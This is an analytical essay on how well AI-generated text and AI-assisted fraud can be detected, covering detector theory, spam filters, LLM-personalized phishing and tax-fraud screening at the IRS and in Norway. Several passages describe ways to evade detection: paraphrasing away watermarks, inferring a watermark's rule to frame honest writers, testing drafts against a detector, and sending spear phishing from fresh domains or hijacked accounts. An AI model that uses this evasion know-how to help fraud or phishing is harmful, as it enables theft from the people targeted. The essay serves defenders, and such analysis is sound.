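AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. How high the AUROC can go depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI and human text. TV is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test can produce between the share of AI texts that get a yes and the share of human texts that do. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

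It follows that a detector that flags a share f of human texts can flag at most f + TV of AI texts. Averaging this limit over every f from 0 to 1, and capping it at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. But AUROC averages over thresholds that no school would use, such as one that flags half of all honest students. At the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

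Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as LLMs get better at imitating people, but their evidence is fairly weak. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. That step discards most of what a detector might notice, so the true distances could be much larger. The theorem is sound, but nobody knows what value of TV to put into it for current models.

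### How more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that a checker often has more than one sample. Suppose the only difference between AI and human sentences is that a certain phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. TV for one sentence is then 0.2. If the sentences are independent, a detector that flags a text when most of its sentences contain the phrase is wrong 40% of the time on one sentence, about 15% of the time on 25 sentences and about 2% of the time on 101.

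In general, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A))

Halving the total variation distance between AI and human text quadruples the amount of text a detector needs, but some amount is always enough unless the two are identically distributed. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, AUROC for existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

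Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text the checker has. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account that may have posted thousands of times. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining an author's short posts together before testing them. An email provider can similarly test the messages in a spam campaign together. A teacher with one essay or an insurer with one letter is much closer to the situation Sadasivan and colleagues describe.

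More text can also make a false accusation look more certain, because one person's sentences aren't independent draws from all human writing. Some honest people use the suspicious phrase in 60% of their sentences, and the detector will flag them more confidently as they write more. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples and find that the checker needs more of them, but no amount of text would clear the honest writer in this example. The checker would need other evidence, such as work the person wrote before LLMs existed.

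### How a detector can increase the use of AI

People choose how much of the work to give an LLM and how much to edit the result, and a detector affects both choices. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models these choices, whereas the discussion so far has treated each text as either human or machine-made.

In their model, a piece of writing has several attributes that affect its quality, but the detector measures only one, such as the number of "delves" or fabricated references. The author gives a share α of the work to an LLM, and the draft is a blend of what each would have produced alone. The author can then edit the draft to lower the measured attribute. The author's payoff is

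quality − penalty if flagged − γ(1 − α) − cost of editing

where γ is the extra cost of doing all the work by hand. Editing costs more than it adds to quality, so nobody would edit if there were no detector.

A small example shows how a detector can backfire. Suppose an author's own draft would be worth 10 points without stylistic tics, and an LLM's draft would be worth 13 because its arguments are better. Each tic lowers a draft's value by one point, and the author's draft has two tics while the LLM's has six. Removing all the tics from either draft takes effort worth 7 points, and writing by hand takes no extra effort.

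| | Left as drafted | Tics edited out |
|---|---|---|
| Author's draft | 8 | 3 |
| LLM's draft | 7 | 6 |

Without a detector, the author writes the piece by hand, for a payoff of 8. Suppose a school then introduces a detector that flags any draft with a tic, and the penalty is severe. The author now has to edit out the tics whether the draft is handwritten or the LLM's, and after editing, the LLM's draft is better. The detector therefore leads the author to start using AI. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because the author already avoids it by removing the tics.

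A detector can also lower quality. For another author, the LLM's arguments are worth 16 points and editing takes 9 points of effort. The LLM's draft has six tics, which reduce its value to 10, so without a detector this author uses it. If a detector flags anything with more than two tics, the author can edit the draft for a net 7 points or write by hand for 8. The author writes by hand, and the reader gets a piece worth 8 instead of 10. A school that wants students to practice writing might be happy with that, but a journal that wants good papers probably wouldn't be.

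Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that detection can't increase LLM use if editing is impossible, or if the detector measures an attribute that improves quality. The first condition would require a detector that paraphrasing can't defeat. The second could hold for a detector that looks for polish, but writers might respond by adding typos, and some tools already do this.

The model more firmly predicts that the measured attribute itself will rise or stay level when LLMs arrive, then fall or stay level when detection starts. To look for this pattern, the researchers sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month for 2013 to 2025 from arXiv, a site for posting research papers. They divided the data into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they picked the 100 words whose frequency had changed most unexpectedly from the first year to the second, and had an LLM sort them into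 style words and topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in the window from October 2022 to September 2025 than in any earlier one, while topic words changed much less.

The words that readers associate with ChatGPT have become rarer, perhaps because authors have learned to delete them or because newer LLMs use them less. The data don't show that authors are deleting them, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't claim that they do. In either case, the decline is poor evidence that people have stopped using AI. In the model, telltale words can become rarer while LLM use goes up.

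The model also assumes that authors know the exact threshold and that human and AI drafts take equal effort to edit. Authors who are unsure of the threshold might edit more than they need to, or avoid the LLM to be safe.

### Does more investment eventually favor the checker?

AI lets both sides do more of what they already do, which resembles an increase in spending by both. Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that this tends to help attackers at first and defenders later would be good news for checkers if it applied to fraud. The argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* is easiest to follow for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

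A · (N − D)/N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has none left to fix.

This depends on two conditions in particular: a weak point must be useless to the attacker once the defender has fully covered it, and the defender must be able to cover every weak point by spending enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, 100 interceptors facing 100 missiles let about 10 through, and 1,000 facing 1,000 let about 100 through. Growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker because no number of interceptors is guaranteed to stop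 every missile.

Some fraud exploits loopholes, such as an insurer's failure to check whether a photograph has appeared in an earlier claim. Closing a loophole stops every attacker from using it, so more investment should eventually favor the checker against this kind of fraud. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when the two sides tend to discover the same flaws. Such overlap may become more common if insurers test their own systems with the AI models that attackers use.

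Mass fraud looks more like the missile case. As in the first insurance example, a tenfold rise in forgeries lets ten times as many through, even if the insurer expands its screening to match. The insurer can't stop them all by flagging every claim, because it would also refuse honest ones. But fraudsters, unlike missiles, may give up if they expect to be caught, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic where they face real penalties.

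The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. But each new image generator can produce forgeries of a kind new to existing detectors, and every new online claims form may have loopholes. Defenders gain the advantage only if they find weaknesses faster than new ones appear. That seems achievable for the rules on a form, but much less likely for judging whether a photograph or a paragraph looks real.

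### What gives each side the last move

An attacker who can run the detector can keep revising a submission until it passes, and AI can automate the revising. Keeping the detector secret slows this down, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* presents efficient methods for making such inferences about simple spam filters. Inferring the rules is easier for someone who files thousands of claims under different names than for a student who hands in one essay and gets one decision, too late to use. But if the school's detector is also sold to students, they can test their drafts before submitting them.

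Updating quickly helps the checker, but being able to reopen a decision may help more. A tax office can run next year's detector on this year's returns, but an insurer that has already paid a stranger abroad gains little from discovering the forgery later. Rechecking also increases the chance that honest people are wrongly flagged. Five independent checks that each flag 1% of honest claimants will flag about 5% of them at least once.

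Checkers can also look for a signal that attackers don't know how to remove. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an LLM's developer builds into its output, for example by making the model favor certain words according to a secret rule. This deliberately raises TV, so the limit on detection hardly matters for unaltered text. Sadasivan and colleagues tested such a watermark on passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). With false positives held at 1%, the detector caught 99.3% of the AI passages, but only 9.7% after another AI model had paraphrased them several times. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar and quality. An attacker can also avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't have one.

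A watermark's secret rule may not stay secret. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and learned enough of its rule for 181 common words to help people write text that the detector took for AI output. Another method, in which the developer stores everything its model writes and searches for matches, was even easier to turn against honest people. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase would go into the database, and the student's original would then match it.

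Pooled data helps checkers most against attackers who repeat themselves. One insurer may see nothing odd in a single claim, while a database shared by twenty insurers shows the same dented car in claims to six of them. LLMs weaken this defense by making every claim letter different at almost no cost. They do less to disguise the bank account that receives the money, and opening a new account for every claim is still slow and risky.

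## Have spam filters held since spammers began using AI?

Spammers reworded messages to get past filters long before LLMs existed, and AI has made the rewording better and almost free. Filters appear to have held against bulk spam, in which a sender mails much the same message to millions of people, but they look much weaker against fraud aimed at a particular person or company. The difference is partly technical and partly due to how the two kinds of attack make money.

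### What a spam email earns

The best measurement of spam's profits comes from *Spamalytics* (2008). Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these emails for an online pharmacy. Only 28 people reached the purchase page, and their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

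The pharmacy emails brought in about $8 in sales per million sent. A million advertising letters cost at least $250,000 at the time, so spam could survive only because sending it was nearly free. Even so, the market price for hiring someone to send spam was a little under $80 per million emails, about ten times what these emails brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators avoided that price by advertising the pharmacy themselves.

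Filters kept spammers' returns low. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, compared with one in 58,000 for Yahoo and none for Hotmail. A spammer who could get ten times as many emails into inboxes might make ten times as many sales, so a small drop in a filter's catch rate can be worth a lot to the spammer.

These margins limit how bulk spammers can use LLMs. In a 2024 test, rewriting a spam email with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost 0.17 cents, or $1,700 per million emails, about 200 times what the pharmacy spam earned. Even at a hundredth of that price, writing a new email for every recipient would have lost money. But a spammer can easily afford a few hundred versions if each goes to thousands of people.

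Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their advertisers took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $1 for every $100 of costs to other people. They thought the costs would have been much higher if companies hadn't spent money on filters.

### How cheap conversation changes a scam

Some scams need a conversation as well as an email. In the "Nigerian" scam, the email offers a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad, and the scammer then has to persuade whoever replies to send money up front. That takes time, and most people who reply never pay.

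Herley points out in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that scammers have false positives too, the people they pursue for nothing. A far-fetched story helps because it puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, so a larger share of the replies is worth pursuing. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012), Herley argues that a more believable email would find more victims but earn less.

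Suppose a scammer can send either kind of story to the same list of addresses, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Far-fetched story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if pursuing a reply costs $50 | $15,000 | –$10,000 |
| Profit if pursuing a reply costs $1 | $19,900 | $39,000 |

When a person has to write every message, only the far-fetched story is profitable. If an LLM can handle each conversation for $1, the believable story earns almost twice as much as the far-fetched one and finds twice as many victims, but it also wastes the time of 980 other people. The believable story becomes the more profitable choice when pursuing a reply costs less than about $22. This comparison assumes that the LLM is as persuasive as the scammer, but the margins are large enough that it could be much less persuasive and still be worth using.

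By reducing the effort of talking to potential victims, AI should also make some rarer kinds of victim worth looking for. Herley calculated that when victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall by a factor of 1,000, because the scammer spends so much effort on people who won't pay.

Defenders can automate conversation too. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an LLM for scambaiting, or answering scammers to waste their time. Netsafe, an online safety organization in New Zealand, launched a chatbot for this in 2017. But scambaiting works less well against scammers who automate their side of the conversation. In one example, 1,000 fake replies would cost a human scammer $50,000 in wasted effort but an automated one only $1,000. Scambaiting might still get a scammer to name the bank account that should receive the money, which a bank could then investigate.

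### How much spam AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a Barracuda study of hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. The researchers used three detectors calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT, and all three showed a steady rise in AI writing after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025.

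The estimate for business email compromise was only 14%. In this fraud, the attacker typically writes to a senior employee, such as a finance director, and asks for a wire transfer. An attacker who sends only a few carefully targeted emails saves little effort by automating the writing, which may be why this figure has grown more slowly.

AI seems to have changed the style of spam more than its tactics. According to Barracuda, AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were about as urgent in tone. Some were reworded copies of each other, which suggests that spammers were testing which versions got through and drew clicks. According to Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025), Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, didn't think AI-written spam was worrying as long as it remained text.

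Even a large rise in the AI-written spam that gets through would hardly show up in data on caught mail. Suppose spammers send 10,000 AI-written emails and 10,000 human-written ones, and the filter catches 99.9% of each. If it then starts catching only 99% of the AI-written ones, the number that reach inboxes rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, but AI's share of the caught mail falls only from 50% to 49.8%.

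### What filters check besides the wording

Rewriting an email changes only its text, and filters also check whether the sender's address is genuine. A bank or other domain owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and add a digital signature to each message. Even if a scammer uses an LLM to imitate the bank's letters perfectly, the email will still fail these checks if it uses the bank's domain in its sender address.

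Email providers also filter by a sender's history, using shared blacklists of computers that have sent spam. One blacklist, the Composite Blocking List, held 4 to 6 million addresses at any given time in 2008. Spammers responded by sending through hijacked computers that weren't yet on the lists. Bulk spam still tends to depend on a limited supply of equipment. Global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer was shut down in 2009, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

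Filters also check links, which have to lead somewhere the scammer controls. A filter can easily group a thousand differently worded emails if they all link to the same site, and once enough people mark one as spam, it can block the rest. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) took ordinary spam from their own inboxes to use in an experiment. Many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links, and the researchers had to keep revising it until it got through.

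An older experiment gives an idea of how much these other signals matter. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. They ran the rewritten emails through the filter with and without most of the headers, the technical lines that include a record of how an email was sent.

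| | Original headers | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before rewriting | 38.3% | 91% |
| Caught spam that passed after rewriting | 9.4% | 73.7% |

The 73.7% figure in the paper's abstract comes from just 137 emails and a filter that missed nearly everything even before the rewriting. With the headers in place, rewriting got fewer than one in ten emails past the filter. The spam was almost 20 years old and SpamAssassin was on its default settings, so neither column is good evidence of how a large email provider's filter would perform today.

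Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* similarly argues for checking every part of an email. Cloudflare sells email protection, but the argument is sound for bulk spam. It is weaker for an attacker who sends only a few emails. Such an attacker can register a new domain with a plausible name, which will pass authentication checks, or take over a real person's account, which already has a good reputation. Sending a million emails would soon ruin either one, but sending twenty might not. If the emails are convincing enough, nobody will report them.

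### What Google reports about Gmail and ads

Google said in December 2024 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It repeated the figure for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), by which time LLMs were writing about half of the spam in Barracuda's data. Nobody outside Google can check the figure, and the amount of spam reaching inboxes could change greatly while the figure remained true. In the Storm experiment, Gmail kept about 99.993% of the pharmacy spam out of test inboxes. If ten times as much had got through, Gmail would still have blocked more than 99.9%.

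Google also uses LLMs for defense. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits a new LLM with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports a day. If Gmail was already stopping nearly everything, the extra 20% probably reflects growth in spam or a broader definition of it. Wen also says that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, despite a surge in email. This is the most useful figure in the account because, unlike a count of blocked mail, it gives some evidence of what reached people, although people don't report scams they fail to recognize.

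Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, a small test of real email services, reports that Gmail let through 86% of 63 AI-written phishing emails. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google. Almost all malicious mail is bulk mail, with repeated links and senders that other users have already reported, whereas the Teesside emails were new. Barracuda has estimated that spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors an email to its target, makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. By that estimate, a filter could block 99.9% of phishing emails while missing all spear phishing.

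Google reports similar success with advertisements. In 2025, it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads, including 602 million associated with scams, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. The total was 5.1 billion in 2024 and 5.5 billion in 2023, according to PPC Land. As with insurers' counts of detected fraud, the jump could come from more bad ads, better detection or both. Google also says it caught over 99% of ads that broke its rules before anyone saw them, though even 1% of 8.3 billion would be 83 million ads. Google can't count ads it never detected, so if there were any, the true share is lower.

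Advertising gives the checker some advantages that email doesn't. Google can verify who an advertiser is before running any ads, and its AI considers the account's age and behavior as well as the ad itself. Google says it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, which it attributes to its Gemini models getting better at identifying an ad's purpose. If so, AI has reduced harm to honest advertisers while catching more bad ads. But Google doesn't say how many of the 24.9 million accounts it suspended that year were suspended wrongly.

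### Fraud aimed at one person

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* provides the clearest evidence of what AI adds to targeted attacks. Stefan Czybik and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to staff at a German university and counted clicks on the links. LLMs personalized most of the tailored emails, while a senior researcher wrote 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

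| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4,331 | 3.9% |
| Personalized by LLMs | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a human | 100 | 24.2% |

The generic emails are not quite a fair baseline because most went to people with no public information online, who couldn't receive a personalized email. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked. Among comparable people, personalization seems to have raised the click rate by a factor closer to two than to three. The human result rests on 24 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

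Even so, the LLM emails were much cheaper, at about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. At a wage of $20 an hour, the human emails would have cost about $2.30 each, or almost $10 per click. At 30 cents per click, if only one click in a thousand led to a theft, each theft would cost the attacker $300. That would be far too much for someone selling pills but very little for someone trying to redirect a company's wire transfer.

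The university whitelisted the sending server to let every email through its spam filter, so these click rates don't measure how well the filter works. When the researchers ran the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. But the links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that inspects links had less to detect than in a real attack. The researchers also noted that the filter could have caught the campaign by looking for its sender names once those were known. An attacker who wrote to only a few people would be less likely to reveal such a pattern.

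Real attackers could probably do better than these LLMs. The university had warned its staff about phishing a week before the emails began, and the researchers used small models that could run on a single graphics processor and are far less capable than today's best. Heiding and colleagues had already used stronger models than these in 2024, and 54% of recipients clicked on the AI's emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, who had signed up expecting marketing emails. The human experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI tailored its emails to each person.

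One possible defense is to check facts that an attacker can't change by rewriting the email. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that LLM-written spear phishing evaded almost all the detectors it tested. It proposes comparing emails with a knowledge base instead of looking for signs of past phishing, such as urgent keywords. For example, a filter that knows a bank's real domain can flag an email that claims to be from the bank but comes from another domain. This would not help if the attacker had taken over a real account at the bank.

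Czybik and colleagues recommend assuming that some people will click and limiting the damage when they do. If a login also requires a code from the employee's phone, a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Requiring a code does less against business email compromise, where the attacker only needs to persuade someone who is already allowed to make payments.

Reported losses and complaints don't yet show how much AI has added to fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission put reported fraud losses at $12.5 billion in 2024, but that includes fraud by phone, text message and social media as well as email, whether or not it involved AI. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, as Heiding and colleagues note, but ChatGPT existed for little more than the last year of that period.

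Those complaints cast some doubt on the most dramatic claims about AI. In 2023 SlashNext, an email security company, reported that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265%, or almost fourteenfold. If filters had let through the same share as before and people had kept reporting phishing at the same rate, complaints should have risen about as much, but they didn't even triple in four years. Filters may have stopped most of the additional emails, or SlashNext may have overstated the increase. For targeted fraud, the number of emails hardly matters, since a single wire transfer can cost a company more than years of pharmacy spam.

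## Does AI help tax authorities more than tax cheats?

A tax office usually knows more about a taxpayer than an email provider knows about a stranger who writes to one of its users, because employers and banks report what they have paid the taxpayer. AI can make a false tax return more convincing, but it can't change what an employer has reported. Tax authorities therefore seem well placed, with or without AI, to catch people who lie about income that someone else reports. They are much weaker where only the taxpayer knows the facts, which is also where forged documents are most useful.

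### How tax offices choose which returns to check

Many Americans pay too much tax during the year and get a refund from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) after they file a return. A thief who knows someone's name and Social Security number can file a false return in that name and try to collect a refund.

TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), a report from the US Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, describes how the IRS screens returns for identity theft before paying refunds. In the 2025 filing season, the IRS used 76 filters that look for features of known and suspected thefts. When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and tries to confirm the filer's identity from data it already has. If it can't, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity online, by phone, by mail or in person.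 Taxpayers who prove their identity get their refunds unless another check raises a concern. If they can't, or if they say someone else filed the return, the IRS stops processing it.

An audit usually comes later and checks whether the figures are right. The IRS can audit only a small share of returns, so a computer compares each one with similar returns and scores how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. The scoring formula comes from audits of randomly chosen returns. The IRS may also audit taxpayers because they are connected to someone it is already auditing. More recently, the IRS has used AI to help choose which organizations to audit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

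### What happened to 7.5 million suspicious returns

TIGTA gives these results for the identity theft filters. (The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| | 2024 | 2025, to late November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 4.4 million | 3.0 million | 7.5 million |
| Refunds claimed on them | $42.5 billion | $39.6 billion | $82.1 billion |
| Confirmed identity theft | 185,000 | 144,000 | 329,000 |
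| Revenue protected | $4.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion |

In 2024, the filters selected 4.4 million returns. When the IRS compiled the figures that December, it had confirmed 185,000 of them, or about 4%, as thefts and found about 2.4 million to be legitimate. It had not yet put the other 1.8 million or so in either group, so the share that were thefts may be higher than 4%.

The IRS keeps evaluating a selected return until it reaches a decision. A thief who can't pass the identity check has good reason to ignore the letter, but an honest person may also have moved house or overlooked it. The filters' precision in 2024 was between about 4%, if every open case was an honest return, and about 45%, if every one was a theft. The $7.0 billion in protected revenue could also rise if the IRS later confirms more thefts.

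By a slightly different count, the share of selected returns that were legitimate fell from an average of 59% in 2018 to 2022 to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. This looks like progress, although some of it may disappear as the IRS closes more of the recent cases. The 2.4 million honest filers selected in 2024 were about 1.4% of the 163.5 million people and couples who filed.

The IRS asked most people whose returns it selected to prove their identity. It sent 3.7 million of these letters in 2024, and over the two years it cleared only 955,000 selected returns without sending one. After people proved their identity, the IRS took another 13 days on average to process their returns. TIGTA didn't assess how long people took to reach that point.

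Missed thefts also hurt honest taxpayers, because a victim whose account already shows a false return currently waits about 18 months for the IRS to sort it out. If each of the 185,000 thefts confirmed in 2024 would otherwise have caused such a wait, the filters saved victims about 100 million days of waiting, or about 42 days for each of the 2.4 million honest people selected. By this crude measure, the filters helped honest taxpayers more than they hurt them if the average delay was shorter than 42 days. But some of the thefts might have failed anyway, and a late refund can be serious for someone who needs it to pay rent.

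The table shows no surge in identity theft due to AI. Confirmed cases fell in 2025, but so did the number of returns selected, and a fraudulent return that got past the filters wouldn't appear in either figure.

### What happened when the IRS widened a filter

Catching more thieves can have drawbacks, as one change to the IRS's filters shows. Some filters had excluded returns with a certain feature, which TIGTA redacted from its report. After noticing more fraud among these returns, the IRS ended the exclusion in 2024.

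| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 78,000 | 263,000 |
| Share legitimate | 22% | 50% |
| Legitimate returns selected | about 17,000 | about 132,000 |
| Other returns selected | about 61,000 | about 132,000 |

The number of returns that were either thefts or still in doubt roughly doubled, while the number of honest people affected rose almost eightfold. About 62% of the 185,000 additional returns were legitimate, so the overall figure of 50% makes the change look better than it was. The legitimate share for 2024 may rise further, since the IRS had less time to review those returns. The change may still have been worthwhile, because without it thieves could have kept using a feature that exempted them from some of the filters.

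### Why an employer's report matters more than a clever model

The IRS can use a model to identify suspicious returns, but a third-party report, such as an employer's wage statement, can provide the correct figure. A computer can then compare the return with the report in a fraction of a second. A better forgery doesn't help because the IRS isn't relying on the taxpayer's documents.

In the earlier Allingham-Sandmo example, a taxpayer reports everything only if the chance of an audit is at least 50%. For wages, an employer's report can raise the chance of exposure to nearly 100%. Suppose the tax office has no such report on a plumber's cash jobs and audits 1% of plumbers. Even if AI let it audit 10%, a plumber who cared only about money would still hide the cash.

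The best evidence on this comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), which describes an experiment that Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and left the other half unaudited. People had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on around 40% of the income that only they reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

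The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither affected how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

These results help explain why people cheat on their taxes less than simple models predict. Many would be caught immediately if they tried. Even a thorough audit can miss cash income, so true evasion on self-reported income was probably higher than the experiment found. The experiment also predates generative AI by more than a decade. AI could make both audits and false records cheaper, but it seems unlikely to close such a large gap in evasion between the two kinds of income.

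Third-party reports can only stop a false refund if they arrive in time. In the US, employers must send wage statements to the IRS by January 31, around the time people start filing. Reports on pension payments and some gambling winnings aren't due until March 31. TIGTA found that in the 2024 filing season, when the 20 million returns listing pension income came in, the IRS had no matching report for 15 million of them. Those returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. The IRS also lacked reports for 1 million of the 1.3 million returns listing gambling winnings.

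An earlier deadline would fill this gap, which a better model wouldn't do. TIGTA recommended that the IRS ask for a change in the law, and the IRS agreed. The benefit would be modest. The IRS estimates that earlier reports could protect an extra $944 million over ten years. That is about $94 million a year, or 0.2% of the refunds on those pension returns, though most of the people claiming them are presumably honest.

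Employers' wage reports also do less to stop a thief who has stolen the victim's wage details as well as their Social Security number. The false return might then match the employer's report, so the IRS would have to notice that the wrong person had filed it. AI may make such details easier to collect. In 2026 the IRS's annual list of tax scams named AI as a threat for the first time, partly because it can gather information, according to CFO Dive.

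The IRS also shares warnings about new schemes with state tax agencies, banks and tax software companies. It received 312 alerts in fiscal year 2025 and could act on 94 of them. It credits the program with protecting almost $278 million since 2017, much less than the $7.0 billion from the filters. But some alerts have led the IRS to create new filters or update old ones, so the two figures may be hard to separate.

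### False deductions in Norway

Deductions are often easier to fake than wages because the taxpayer supplies the evidence. In August 2026, the Norwegian Tax Administration warned that it had uncovered extensive attempts to claim fake deductions using false documents made with AI, as ABC Nyheter's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel* (2026) reports. The agency's director, Nina Schanke Funnemark, said AI was making it easier to produce documents that seem credible.

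The authority's press release, as summarized in Digi.no's *Skatteetaten advarer om ny skattesvindel med kunstig intelligens*, also put total wrongful deductions at more than 2 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK), worth about NOK 440 million in tax. The authority had reported five people to the police for helping others make false claims.

The NOK 2 billion covers all the wrongful deductions that the checks found, including any that involved no AI. The authority gave no separate figure for claims with AI-made documents. But OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Documents Used in Large-Scale Tax Fraud in Norway* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole amount to AI-generated documents. The entry's summary was generated by AI. Adding up AI fraud from databases like this one could greatly overstate the total.

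By December, several thousand targeted checks had brought the total to about NOK 2.4 billion, worth more than NOK 500 million in tax, according to Hole (2026), in *Skatteetaten gjorde tusenvis av kontroller. Dette avslørte de*. The authority had focused on returns for earlier years that people resubmitted after the deadline, and found false deductions for travel, cryptocurrency and other financial items. People had tried to support their claims with fictitious information only in some of the worst cases, so many of the others may have involved no forged documents, whether made by AI or by hand.

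A case in Bergen suggests how making documents easier to produce could spread fraud to people who wouldn't attempt it alone. Utrop's *Hundrevis av somaliere i Skatteetatens søkelys etter omfattende skattejuks* (2026) reports that police there have charged a man with serious tax fraud that allegedly gained 13 people over NOK 3 million in tax benefits. Police say the 13 sent him NOK 400,000 in total after the tax authority paid them. He denies guilt and says he was deceived himself. The article doesn't mention AI, but AI would let anyone running such a scheme prepare documents for many more clients.

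The clients still have to file under their own names, which gives the tax authority an advantage an email provider rarely has. The authority can reopen a claim it has already paid, demand the money back with interest, add a penalty of up to 60% and report the client to the police. If one helper's clients all claim similar deductions, catching one may expose the rest.

### How much tax fraud the United States has

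GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimates that fraud costs the US federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year in lost tax, or about 2% to 6% of the tax that people and companies owed for 2022. The estimate combines simulations of fraud and possible fraud in IRS cases, possible fraud within the wider gap between tax owed and tax paid, and evasion in businesses and jobs that people hide from the government.

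GAO's fraud estimate can't show whether AI has increased fraud. The data cover 2018 to 2024, mostly before ChatGPT's release. GAO also produced a single range for the whole period, so earlier and later years can't be compared. Even $10 billion a year of new AI fraud would be only about a twentieth of the width of that range.

The estimate suggests that better screening of refunds could solve only part of the problem. The IRS says that its main screening program prevented $88 billion in invalid and potentially fraudulent refunds from 2018 to 2024, or about $12.6 billion a year. But some of the lost tax is owed by people who file no return, so there is no refund claim to screen.

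### What AI has added at the IRS

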